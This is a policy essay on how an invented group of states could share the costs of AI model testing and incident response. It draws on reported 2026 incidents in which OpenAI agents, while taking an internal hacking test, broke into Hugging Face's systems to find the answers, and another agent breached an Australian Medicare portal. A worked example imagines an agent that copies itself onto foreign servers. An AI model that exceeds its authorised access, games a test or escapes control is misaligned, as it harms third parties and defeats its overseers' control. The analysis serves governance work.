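Every institute could test every model, each could specialise in one subject, or one lead institute could do all the testing while the other states help to pay. Suppose that in the invented group a full evaluation costs $4 million and a second institute can repeat it for $2 million by reusing the tests. Suppose also that when the six divide an evaluation by subject, each institute after the first adds $300,000 for its own dealings with the developer and secure connection.

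| Invented arrangement | Cost per model | Models covered by $60 million |
|---|---|---|
| Every institute tests everything | $14 million | 4 |
| Each institute tests one subject | $5.5 million | 10 |
| One lead institute tests everything | $4 million | 15 |
| One lead, with a second institute repeating half | $5 million | 12 |

Having everyone test everything is the best way to catch mistakes, as the maths problems showed, but it is far too expensive. It may also be impossible, since developers choose who sees an unreleased model. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and withheld it from the public, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States that received it for safety testing (The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*). The institute published its findings six days after the announcement, but other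 governments couldn't check them.

*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, leans towards specialisation. It notes that members shared responsibilities equally by default, which could overburden the newer institutes, and suggests using each member's strengths. The language tests already worked partly like this, because Kenyan staff are much better placed than Singaporean staff to judge an answer in Kiswahili. But specialisation can make the group's knowledge of a whole subject depend on one government. If only D tests for biological risks and D's parliament cuts its institute's budget, the other five can't quickly replace its work.

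Having a single state lead the testing is cheapest, but it concentrates the risk of error. If Singapore had worked alone in 2024, no British or American result would have shown that the 89.9% figure was wrong. A lead state can also lose interest. The United States helped to lead the first exercise, only commented on the cybersecurity analysis in the second and took no part in the third. The third went ahead because Singapore and Britain could run it, helped by software the US centre had published.

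The states that pay a lead institute may also learn little about testing. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. In the third, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. The reports don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role, and they may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. Automated scoring in the third exercise was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and India, where most speakers of Telugu and Hindi live, had no institute in the network to notice the problem. The Hindustan Times opinion piece *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* argues that India needs its own testers partly because it can't check whether foreign models work safely in Indian languages.

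The last arrangement, which the free-riding analysis also favoured, suits the invented group best. The repeats have a price, since they reduce the number of models from 15 to 12. Suppose that each institute overlooks one dangerous weakness in ten, that their mistakes are independent and that the second institute repeats half the tests. The share of weaknesses missed in the 12 models then falls from 10% to 5.5%, but the group misses everything in the three models it drops. If *p* is the chance that a dropped model is dangerous, relative to one of the other 12, the repeats are worthwhile when

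12 × 5.5% + 3 × p < (12 + 3 × p) × 10%

which means that *p* must be below 0.2. The group should therefore pay for repeats only if it can pick out models that are less than a fifth as likely to be dangerous as the rest.

Cheap preliminary tests would help the group choose which models to evaluate fully. According to UK AISI, the French institute recommends starting with light testing when resources are limited and going deeper only where there are signs of a problem. If screening cost $200,000 per model, the group could screen all 59 notable American models of 2025 for $11.8 million. The remaining $48.2 million would pay for nine full evaluations with repeats.

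The institutes able to do the work could take turns leading, with the lead changing from model to model, to spread the skills. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint exercise have direct access to the model and lead at least one part. F has no institute, so it might start by sending two people to work in B's laboratory and later take charge of the tests in its own language.

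### A secretariat and a common fund

Someone has to keep the list of models, book the secure site and chase late results. Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed a small secretariat for the network. Its permanent members would come from the most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, and perhaps one to three other members would rotate. A joint fund would pay for the secretariat and could also support working groups and pay for members that could not otherwise afford to take part. Contributions might be voluntary at first and follow a formula later. Companies and charities could sponsor particular projects if the network had stronger transparency rules.

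At the earlier estimate of $454,000 per post, a five-person secretariat would cost the invented group only about $2.3 million a year. But voluntary donors neglect this kind of expense because it gives ministers nothing visible to announce, such as a new laboratory. Britain can probably afford to coordinate the real network for years, but if it stopped, the other nine members would have to agree on a replacement and a budget at the same time.

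CSIS, which concentrates on who should be in charge, argues that members who contribute more money, time and expertise should have more influence in the long run. It expects this to favour the United States and Britain. Such a rule would give governments a reason to contribute, but in the invented group it would again put A in charge of testing its own models. The six could instead give large contributors more say over the work programme, such as which subjects to study next year, and leave the findings to the evaluators.

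### Which results to share

Sharing results saves money and lets states without access to a model learn about its dangers. But Adan, Guest and Araujo warn that a developer may refuse to cooperate with an institute if the developer expects ten governments to read the results. Some results also concern national security, and a full account of how a model helped to plan a cyberattack would be useful to an attacker. For these reasons they advise against giving the whole network access to unreleased models, but they see little risk in sharing testing software, definitions of an incident and advice on setting up an institute.

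The Canadian institute recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators publish a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive details, such as data on biological weapons or ways to bypass a model's safeguards. Withholding test questions also helps because a developer that obtains them can train its next model to pass. A cost-sharing group can build on this by deciding who receives each kind of output.

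| Output | Who receives it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent warnings | Every state | An unprotected state endangers the others |
| Methods and summaries of findings | The public | Other evaluators can compare and criticise them |
| Detailed results | Contributors with secure systems | Valuable to governments, risky to publish |
| Unpublished test questions | Institutes that run the tests | Developers could train on them |
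| Training and staff placements | Contributors first | Places are limited |

Most general testing tools should probably stay public too. The British and Singaporean institutes publish theirs, and the third joint exercise benefited from American code even though the Americans were absent. A group that kept its tools to itself would lose outsiders' corrections. A group that published them could still reserve hands-on help for contributors.

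Detailed test results are the best reward for paying. A government can learn from them which of its hospitals or power companies use the model and what those operators should change. The group can withhold them from a non-contributor without doing much harm, as long as the public summary states the main dangers. Member F may pay its full share and still lack the secure systems to store the results, in which case it could read them at another member's site.

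Warning a state about dangerous models costs almost nothing, however, and withholding warnings from one that stops paying can cost the others more than the missed payment. Suppose that F stops paying its $1.2 million share of the testing budget and the other five states stop warning it. If a $20 million attack on the five through F's servers then becomes ten percentage points more likely each year, they lose an expected $2 million a year.

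A useful warning includes the model's name, a description of the dangerous behaviour and what operators need to switch off. It doesn't need to include instructions for reproducing the attack. If a weakness is still secret, evaluators can give the developer a short time to fix it before they issue the warning, much as the British team already passes its findings to companies so they can fix problems. Once an attack is under way, the warning should go to everyone immediately.

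### What developers could pay

Developers create much of the need for testing and also benefit from it. CSIS compares safety institutes to the American agency that crash-tests cars, whose ratings manufacturers use in advertising. It also points out that it would be expensive for companies if ten jurisdictions each measured safety differently. A developer might therefore pay a fair amount for one test that six governments accept.

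Under Curl's audit proposal, about 45 AI companies would each pay $200,000 a year to the international organisation that audited them. That is only 5–20% of what a thorough evaluation seems to cost, so states would still subsidise the tests heavily. Curl notes that listed American companies spend an average of $2.2 million a year complying with one financial reporting law. If each of the 45 companies paid that much in audit fees, the total would be $99 million, almost the whole budget of the invented group. But many of them may build nothing very dangerous, and a large flat fee would hurt small companies most.

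Illinois has taken a different approach with Senate Bill 315, which deals with audit duties for frontier developers. When a law requires a company to be audited and names no other payer, the company pays the auditor and usually chooses it, as with financial audits. This saves public money but makes the auditor a supplier to the company it audits.

The White House accord of September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, provides for an external auditor, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism (Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026)). Under these terms, the audited company would presumably pay for the auditor as well.

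That same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators to check the most powerful systems. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. It is unclear from the published accounts of these pledges who would pay the evaluators. Evaluators who work in a developer's offices and depend on it for their pay may come to resemble its own staff. If governments pay instead, taxpayers would fund a service that some of the world's richest companies could easily afford.

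In an October 2026 open letter, described in Report, around 400 scientists argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. They called for strict containment whenever an organisation develops or tests AI systems capable of cyberattacks, including keeping frontier models off outside networks at first. Such rules would make testing more expensive for institutes as well as companies, which strengthens the case for sharing a few secure sites and asking developers to help pay for them.

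### How influenza companies pay the WHO

Companies already help fund an international safety network in public health. National laboratories send influenza viruses to a World Health Organization (WHO) network that studies them and supplies manufacturers with material for vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu, complaining that foreign companies used them to make vaccines it couldn't afford. The WHO's members responded in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework.

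Under the framework, manufacturers of influenza vaccines, medicines and diagnostic tests that use the network make a yearly "partnership contribution". The contributions are supposed to total half the network's running costs. The WHO put those costs at about $56.5 million in 2010, which led to a target of $28 million a year. A formula based mainly on influenza sales divides the sum among the companies. The WHO has used most of the money to prepare countries for a pandemic and kept the rest for responding to one.

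Not every company has paid in full or on time. The framework is a resolution of the WHO's member states, not a treaty, and the companies aren't parties to it. Companies sign binding contracts to receive certain virus samples, but the WHO has less legal power to enforce the yearly payment. An AI group that copied the arrangement should expect some late or missing payments, and shouldn't rely on company money for work that can't be interrupted.

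A more serious limitation of the precedent is that influenza manufacturers need the network's viruses to make an up-to-date vaccine, whereas in AI testing the institutes need access to the companies' models. A developer that dislikes the fee can withhold both its money and its model. The group would need to offer something in return, such as one recognised test in place of six, or the six governments could require developers to take and pay for the test before selling to their ministries.

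The invented states could quite easily fit company contributions into their existing formula by charging developers, instead of states, for the part based on frontier development. That part came to $30 million, of which A owed $24 million. It happens to be half the testing budget, the same share that influenza companies are asked to cover.

| Invented payer | Developers pay nothing | Developers pay $30 million |
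|---|---|---|
| A | $57 million | $33 million |
| B | $17 million | $14 million |
| C | $10.5 million | $9 million |
| D | $8.5 million | $7 million |
| E | $5 million | $5 million |
| F | $2 million | $2 million |
| Developers | $0 | $30 million |

This would answer the complaint from A's ministers that the formula punishes their country for its companies' success. It wouldn't change E's or F's bills. If every developer refused to pay, the states' $70 million would still cover the $55 million core. The six states should agree beforehand that A can't count its companies' payments as its own contribution. Otherwise A could subtract another $24 million from its $33 million bill.

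### Keeping paid evaluators honest

An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. It may lose next year's contract if it reports that a model is too dangerous to release, and a rival may win the work by promising fewer difficulties. Even without being dishonest, an evaluator can stop testing a little sooner, and nobody will know what it would have found in another week.

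The best evidence on remedies comes from factory pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

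The same package would suit AI testing, though it might work less well. A technician can cheaply repeat a pollution reading and compare it with a legal limit. Repeating half an AI evaluation would cost the hypothetical group an assumed $1 million, and two competent teams may disagree in good faith, as happened in the joint exercises. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment or pooled payment would achieve alone.

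Pooling the fees is the easiest part. Developers would pay into the group's fund according to a formula, and the fund would pay the evaluators, so no company could reward an evaluator for a favourable report. Basing the fee on a company's size rather than on the number of tests also removes the temptation to describe a new model as a minor update to avoid another bill.

The secretariat could then assign evaluators by lot from a list of qualified institutes and private firms. Government institutes need random assignment as much as private firms do. A's institute doesn't depend on fees, but it may hesitate to condemn a company that employs thousands of voters and pays a lot of tax. Every team should therefore include at least one evaluator from outside the developer's home state. If a developer objects to sending an unreleased model abroad, the foreign evaluator could work at a secure site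 in A.

Pooled fees don't protect evaluators who rely on a company for things other than money, such as access to its models. Adan and colleagues describe an African project that tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic through the companies' online services, using free credits from OpenAI. Several of the project's co-authors worked for OpenAI. The team published independently, but the companies could have ended its access at any time. None of the access programmes that Adan and colleagues reviewed renews automatically over the long term.

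Each developer's agreement with the group should therefore guarantee access for several years, cover models that the evaluators choose, and let them publish their findings, except for information both sides have agreed to keep secret. The developer could correct factual errors before publication but could not veto the conclusions. If it cut off access early, the group could publish that fact and the evaluators' findings to that point.

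## Paying for the response to an AI incident

The invented group's $15 million surge reserve is for incidents that testing fails to prevent. Two incidents in 2026 give some idea of what such a reserve would have to pay for and how late a government may learn that it needs one.

### The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches

Hugging Face is an American company whose website hosts other people's AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI agents taking an internal test of hacking ability broke into its systems to look for the answers. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, shut the agents out and rebuilt the affected machines. It also brought in outside forensic specialists and informed the police, but at that point it still didn't know whose agents they were.

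OpenAI didn't know either. Its security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They made the connection when they asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that it already had, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents using the internet without permission, but the managers who dealt with a related problem in early July hadn't understood its significance.

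The two companies' investigations were very different in size. Hugging Face had to reconstruct about 17,000 recorded actions on its own systems, which took hours with AI tools. OpenAI had to find out what else its agents had done, and by early August it had searched more than 7 billion logs, using 3 million hours of processor time. Experts told Forlini (2026, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*) that this processor time was worth between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the chips. Forlini considers $7 million a safe estimate, but adds that OpenAI may have diverted processors from research rather than spent extra money. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by October a wider review was costing OpenAI more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, the invented group's reserve would last 30 days.

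Hugging Face's disclosure does not include a figure for the company's costs. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, decided not to sue and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power instead. TechSpot reported that OpenAI had not publicly agreed by late July. The $100 million is a demand, so it is poor evidence of what the response cost.

The other breach did less damage, but the response was much slower. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. OpenAI discovered the breach only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to review its agents' past behaviour. The date comes from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare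 breach* (2026).

| Stage of the Medicare case | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had recorded it (by 12 August) | 54 |
| From then until OpenAI emailed the responsible agency (10 September) | 29 |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 9 |

OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where the agency's staff found it almost 36 hours later. Australia's AI Safety Institute and its national cyber security coordinator also waited nine days. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised for the delay and told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to establish more facts first. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. The company has since promised to notify victims immediately, even if it has only partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian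 inquiry on breaches* (2026).

Australian taxpayers paid for most of the work in Australia, at least at first. The agency's security team confirmed the weakness, and the government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation with help from its signals intelligence agency. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the government also decided to move the data to a newer site. These agencies have their own budgets, so much of the cost will probably never be billed separately.

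### Deciding when to release the money

Before an incident, the states have to agree on a rule for when a reserve pays out. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria, which assessors go through in order, for deciding whether an incident needs an international response.

| Criterion | What the assessors ask |
|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Did an AI system help to cause the event, and how confident can we be? |
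| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, as some do for military systems? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with weapons of mass destruction, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control of it? |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together. |
| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and was it at least severe? |
| 6. Spread | Does containment require several countries to work together? |
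| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a failure that could recur elsewhere? |

The three possible results are "escalate", which means that states need to coordinate a response, "alert", which means that they should share information or offer support, and "discard", which means that no international action is necessary. Severe harm that spreads across borders escalates at once, and so does anything that meets the third criterion, even if nobody has been harmed yet.

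Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents. Five escalated, including a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. Two produced alerts, one of them about an AI agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its code. The researchers discarded the other three. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part in an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, and a case of military targeting fell outside the scope. In the third case, OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. AI might have helped to detect that danger but did not cause it.

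The test is more useful for finding gaps than for measuring accuracy. Ten incidents are a small sample, and other assessors might have judged some of them differently. Two of the five incidents that escalated, one involving sexualised deepfakes and the other psychological harm to chatbot users, did not reach the scale's "severe" level in any single category of harm. They escalated only when the researchers assessed many smaller harms together.

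They also identified four blind spots in existing rules, all of which matter to a fund:

- Most of the reporting duties in the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier models apply only after harm has occurred. A fund with the same rule could not pay to stop an escaped agent before it reached a hospital.
- Both laws assess incidents one at a time. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Many of these might look too small to justify a joint response, but together they point to one developer's problem.
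- Some thresholds are impossible for a developer to check, and others are very high. California's include harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in property damage, so an incident that cost $12 million to contain could fall far below them.
- Some harms have no beginning or end. About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, by OpenAI's estimate. If that counted as an incident, the fund would be paying permanently. Gomez and colleagues suggest acting when such a figure rises abnormally.

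No choice of criteria can make up for missing information. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers see most early warning signs first and have the least reason to report them. The Medicare case shows how much time can be lost as a result. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

The six could use these results to control spending. After an alert, a state would be entitled to help from the duty team, whose salaries the group already pays, but it could draw on the reserve only after an escalation. The Hugging Face breach would probably have been escalated because OpenAI had lost control of its agents. The Medicare breach is harder to classify. Like the Hugging Face breach, it involved an agent acting without authorisation, but so did the attack on the software maintainer, which produced only an alert.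 An alert would have been enough for Medicare, since Australia mainly needed to know about the breach sooner.

The group should not make payment depend on knowing which developer is responsible. Hugging Face contained the attack against it without knowing this, so a reserve that required the information would have paid nothing during the emergency.

### Four ways to pay for outside help

International schemes in other fields have tried several payment rules. After Chernobyl, states adopted a convention on assistance after nuclear accidents. Under it, a country that asks for help may have to reimburse the countries that provide it, unless they waive the cost. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a register of the teams and equipment that each state is prepared to send. The six earlier considered the formula for dividing victims' claims in a separate treaty, the nuclear compensation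 convention.

The EU Cybersecurity Reserve relies on private companies that the EU contracts in advance, so a government under attack doesn't have to find a supplier or negotiate a price. If nobody needs the companies' help during an incident, they can spend the contracted time on preparedness work.

The World Health Organization has a contingency fund that releases money at the start of a health emergency, before donors have responded to an appeal. Donors are supposed to refill it afterwards.

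Under the International Charter "Space and Major Disasters", space agencies give responders free satellite images after disasters such as floods and earthquakes, and each agency covers its own costs.

To compare these rules, suppose an AI incident in state E costs $12 million to contain. E does $3 million of the work itself and gets the other $9 million from outside.

| Rule, applied to the invented incident | Who pays for the outside help at first | Who bears the $9 million in the end |
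|---|---|---|
| Nuclear assistance | Assisting states | E, unless they waive the bill |
| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | The common budget, partly in advance | The common budget |
| WHO contingency fund | The fund | Donors, if they refill it |
| Space charter | Assisting states | Assisting states |

Reimbursement looks fair but could discourage E from asking for help. E's indicative share for the whole scheme is $5 million a year, so a bill of $9 million might make its finance ministry hesitate while the agent spread to other countries. Free help avoids this problem and works well when the help is relatively cheap, such as one more set of images from a satellite already in orbit, but a hundred specialists who leave their jobs for six weeks are expensive.

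Pre-arranged contracts and a contingency fund are better suited to large, urgent costs, but the group would have to pay the contractors something even in a year without incidents, and a fund that donors don't refill will fail at the next emergency. The six could combine all four rules by not charging for small contributions, signing contracts in advance, paying the contractors from the fund and asking the developer, rather than E, for reimbursement.

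### A worked incident

In this invented example, a developer in A is testing an agent when it breaks into a hospital booking system in E and starts copying itself to servers in F. The response has five stages.

The developer notices the incident within hours and calls the group's duty team. The incident lead finds that the developer has lost control of the agent, which meets the third trigger criterion, and warns all six governments. Each government has registered a contact who answers at any hour, so the warning doesn't go to a public inbox.

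State E asks for help on a standard form that lists what it needs and which systems the responders may enter. The incident lead can approve the first $2 million alone. For anything above that, two states other than E must agree within 12 hours, and no state has a veto.

**Deployment.** B and C send 50 government specialists between them, E assigns 75 of its own, and 100 contractors start work under existing contracts. The duty team also provides an AI model it has vetted for analysing attacks. Hugging Face needed such a model when commercial models would not process its attack records because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

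**Payment.** The work takes six weeks. At IFP's rate of $350,000 a year, a government specialist costs about $40,000 for that period, so B and C absorb $2 million and E pays $3 million. The contractors charge $50,000 each, or $5 million in total, and the group rents $2 million of computing power. The reserve advances the $7 million for contractors and computing. At about $3 per processor-hour, a rate derived from OpenAI's October figures, $2 million buys some 670,000 hours, less than a quarter of what OpenAI had used by early August.

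**Recovery.** The developer owes the reserve $7 million, but the group waives $1 million because the developer reported the incident promptly. The developer repays the remaining $6 million within 90 days.

| Invented payer | Pays during the response | Final cost |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | $2 million | $2 million |
| E | $3 million | $3 million |
| Reserve | $7 million | $1 million |
| Developer | $0 | $6 million |
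| Total | $12 million | $12 million |

The reserve falls from $15 million to $8 million during the response, then recovers to $14 million when the developer repays $6 million. If the states replace the remaining $1 million according to their indicative shares, A pays $570,000 and F pays $20,000. If the developer had repaid nothing, the states would have had to replace $7 million, and A's share would have been nearly $4 million.

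If a second incident of the same size occurred before the developer repaid, the reserve could advance another $7 million, but it would have only $1 million left for a third. Sharing the costs therefore lets the reserve cover more incidents, since it could not have paid the full $12 million twice. The risk of further incidents is also why the 90-day deadline matters. If the developer could wait for a court to decide, the reserve might stay half empty for years. It is better for the developer to pay first and get its money back if it later wins the dispute.

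E's $3 million is a quarter of the total cost. The group could charge every affected state the same fraction, up to that state's indicative share for the year. F would then pay at most $2 million for an incident like this one, and the reserve would advance the extra $1 million.

The reserve shouldn't pay for a developer to search its own logs. As the Hugging Face case shows, that search can cost far more than containing the attack, and only the developer can do it. The search also gives the developer better information about its product, and the other five states have no reason to pay for that.

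### When the developer should repay

The case for repayment is clearest when the developer itself was running the agent that caused the incident, as in both 2026 breaches. The developer decided to run the agent and was best placed to contain it, so it should repay the group even if nobody can prove carelessness, a rule lawyers call strict liability. If a customer deliberately used the model to attack someone, the group should seek repayment from the customer first, and from the developer only if it had neglected safeguards it had promised. If a stranger modified a freely downloadable model, there may be nobody to bill, and the reserve has to cover the loss.

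Existing law offers some support for making developers repay response costs but leaves a lot unsettled. Legal responsibility will probably remain with the organisations that develop, deploy or control an AI system, according to Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026). Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, is less certain about criminal law, because cybercrime laws may not fit an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where nobody directed the agents. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Australia's taskforce is considering whether OpenAI committed an offence. A cost-sharing group would do better to rely on a contract. The agreement that gives its evaluators access to a developer's models could also require repayment and state that repayment is not an admission of guilt.

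Without such a contract, E would have to prove its claim with evidence from computers in A, and the two countries might disagree about which court should hear the case, whose law applies and how much compensation is due. Responsibility can also run through several companies. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a free American model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the company that deployed it may be liable at home, but the position of the American developer is unclear.

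Tran discusses reversing the burden of proof as one remedy. Once E shows that the attack came from the developer's systems, the developer would have to repay unless it proved that its agent was not the cause. This is reasonable, since the developer has the logs. But it helps only if E can trace the attack to those systems, which Australia might never have done.

Repayment also gives a developer a reason to keep quiet. Suppose that the developer in the worked incident would owe $6 million if it reported the attack, or $7 million plus a penalty if it stayed silent and somebody else traced it. If *q* is the probability of being traced, silence costs more than reporting when

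q × ($7 million + penalty) > $6 million

To make reporting worthwhile, the penalty for staying silent has to exceed $5 million if the chance of being traced is 50%, and $23 million if it is 20%. A damaged reputation or a criminal investigation would count towards that sum, so the actual fine could be lower. The $1 million discount for prompt reporting is a weak incentive on its own, so the six states would need national laws that punish failure to report. A's law would matter most because the developer is there.

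The group should also be careful about accepting repayment in computing credits. OpenAI reportedly sells computing power at a 70% margin. If that margin applied and OpenAI met Hugging Face's demand for $100 million with credits at its normal prices, the credits would cost it about $30 million to provide.

### Public money for a private risk

Governments use public money to compensate people injured by vaccines. A vaccinated person also protects others, so the public has a reason to share the risk. Tran questions whether the same reasoning applies to AI. It is less clear that the public gets a comparable benefit from a company's AI model. If taxpayers cover the losses while shareholders keep the profits, the company receives a subsidy.

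This is a good argument against using the reserve to compensate victims or rescue a developer, but a weaker one against using it to pay for containment. When responders remove a rogue agent from F's servers, they protect hospitals in the other five states, whether or not the model that caused the incident was useful to anyone. Because containment depends partly on the weakest state, waiting for the right company to pay could cost everyone more than advancing the money. The public subsidy is also small if the developer repays most of the advance. In the worked incident, though, B, C, E and the reserve still lose a total of $6 million. A stricter group could charge the developer for all $12 million and use the reserve only when it can't identify the developer or the developer can't pay.

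Private insurance could eventually cover some of this risk. Tran notes that insurers are already testing policies for losses from chatbots' false answers, where the victim and the size of the loss are fairly easy to identify. For catastrophic risks such as nuclear accidents, governments often have to cover losses above the limit that private insurers will accept. An AI group could require each developer to hold insurance or a deposit large enough to repay one advance. Insurers would first have to decide whether an intrusion by an AI agent counts as an ordinary cyberattack, a question Clyde & Co also raises.

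### Whether guaranteed help weakens prevention

A state that knows others will help may spend less on protecting itself. Suppose replacing E's old hospital booking system would cost $500,000 a year and reduce the yearly chance of the $12 million incident from 20% to 10%. If E had to pay for the whole response, the new system would save it an average of $1.2 million a year, so E would buy it. Under the group's rules, E pays only $3 million per incident, so the new system would save it an average of $300,000 a year, and E might keep the old one.

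That calculation leaves out the damage to E's hospitals, which the reserve doesn't cover. If each incident also did $10 million of damage in E, the new system would save E $1.3 million a year, more than enough to justify the expense. A fund that pays for the response but not the damage therefore leaves most of the incentive in place. The problem is more serious when the damage occurs elsewhere, because F gains little from protecting servers that an agent uses to attack other countries. The other five should therefore help pay for F's defences.

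The Medicare portal was an outdated system, and Kwon told the inquiry that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. That is probably sensible advice, though it also serves the interests of the company whose agents broke in. A developer that contains its agents properly protects every website at once, while 100 victims would each have to pay for their own improvements. The group should expect both developers and website owners to take precautions, but developers should bear most of the cost.

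The six could set basic conditions for E, such as installing urgent security updates, keeping its emergency contact staffed and taking part in exercises. If E failed to meet them, the group would still send help, because refusing would endanger the others, but it could charge E half the cost instead of a quarter, with no upper limit. E's expected saving from the new booking system would then rise to $600,000 a year, so buying it would pay off even without counting the damage.

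The same approach would influence a large developer less. A $6 million repayment equals what OpenAI was spending on its review every 12 days in October. The group could charge more for repeated incidents, but the larger financial pressure would have to come from liability for the damage, or from governments that can stop a developer from running an agent it can't contain.

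## Checking a draft arrangement against withdrawal, arrears and a veto

The invented group now has a $100 million plan, a $55 million core, a $15 million reserve and a share for each state. Before anyone signs, the six states should work out what would happen if members stopped cooperating. The test below uses the shares that cap A at 35% and hold F at 2%, which come to $35 million for A, $26.1 million for B, $16.1 million for C, $13.1 million for D, $7.7 million for E and $2 million for F.

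### Three failures, one after another

Suppose a new government in A decides to leave. The other five states' shares total $65 million, which covers the whole core and leaves $10 million for more tests. Without the cap, A's share would have been $57 million, leaving the other five with $43 million, $12 million less than the core costs. They would have to dismiss the duty team or give up two fifths of the core testing.

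The five could try to raise their contributions from $43 million to $55 million after A left. Each would have to pay 28% more, just as its parliament was asking whether the arrangement still made sense. With a cap, the states do that bargaining while A is still a member.

However, the group has only invited the five to pay the $65 million, and the earlier calculation of shares suggested that under such a low cap they might do better to pay nothing and rely on A. A group that prefers a higher cap can get similar protection from standby shares, which the states agree on at the start but use only if the largest contributor leaves. Raising $55 million on the uncapped scale would require standby shares of $21.7 million from B, $13.4 million from C, $10.9 million from D, $6.4 million from E and $2.6 million from F.

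Next, B and C run into budget trouble and each pays half its share. Income falls to $43.9 million, $11.1 million short of the core. A full reserve can cover that gap once, which leaves $3.9 million for incidents. The hospital incident in the earlier example needed an advance of $7 million, so the group could keep its staff but not pay for a response of that size. If B and C again paid only half their shares the following year, the remaining $3.9 million would cover about a third of the gap, and the group could not fully fund the core.

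| Invented failure | Income with A capped at 35% | Income with no cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $100 million |
| A leaves | $65 million | $43 million |
| A leaves, then B and C pay half | $43.9 million | $29.3 million |

Without the cap, the reserve would last less than a year. With it, much smaller arrears than these could still leave the core short, because the five have only $10 million to spare once A has gone. This happens if B and C each withhold more than 24% of their shares, or if B alone withholds 40%.

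Finally, D refuses to approve the next budget. If the group decides by consensus and has no fallback rule, its authority to spend ends with the old budget. It would have $43.9 million of income, and perhaps some of the reserve, but no permission to pay the duty team. If the core plan continues automatically, the team keeps working and D can block only the additional tests. The group couldn't afford those tests anyway after A's departure and the arrears, so D's veto would have almost no effect that year.

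The third failure also exposes a mistake in the earlier draft, which let five of the six states approve spending above the core. Once A has left, approval requires all five remaining states, so each has a veto again. If each accepts a proposal with probability 0.95, as before, the chance of approval is 0.77. Requiring "all members but one" would raise it to 0.98.

### A catalogue with one payer

In April 2025, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue came within a day of losing its only funder. Security teams around the world use its numbers to identify software flaws. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs the catalogue under a contract with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* reports that the US government has been the sole funder since the catalogue began, and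 argues that other countries should help to pay for a global public good. Those countries are in much the same position as B to F when A buys $30 million of testing alone.

On 15 April, a leaked letter from a MITRE vice president warned that MITRE's CVE contract would expire the next day (KrebsOnSecurity, *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database*, 2025). MITRE would then have stopped adding flaws to the catalogue, and the website would eventually have gone offline, though old records would have remained available elsewhere. That evening, CISA used an option in the contract to extend it by 11 months (The Record, *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE for 11 months*). The service did not stop, and neither account mentions any cuts to it.

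The catalogue's annual cost is harder to establish. The Record gives the contract's value as $57.8 million, while KrebsOnSecurity found an award of about $40 million the year before. MITRE's letter also concerned several related programmes, so neither figure is for the catalogue alone.

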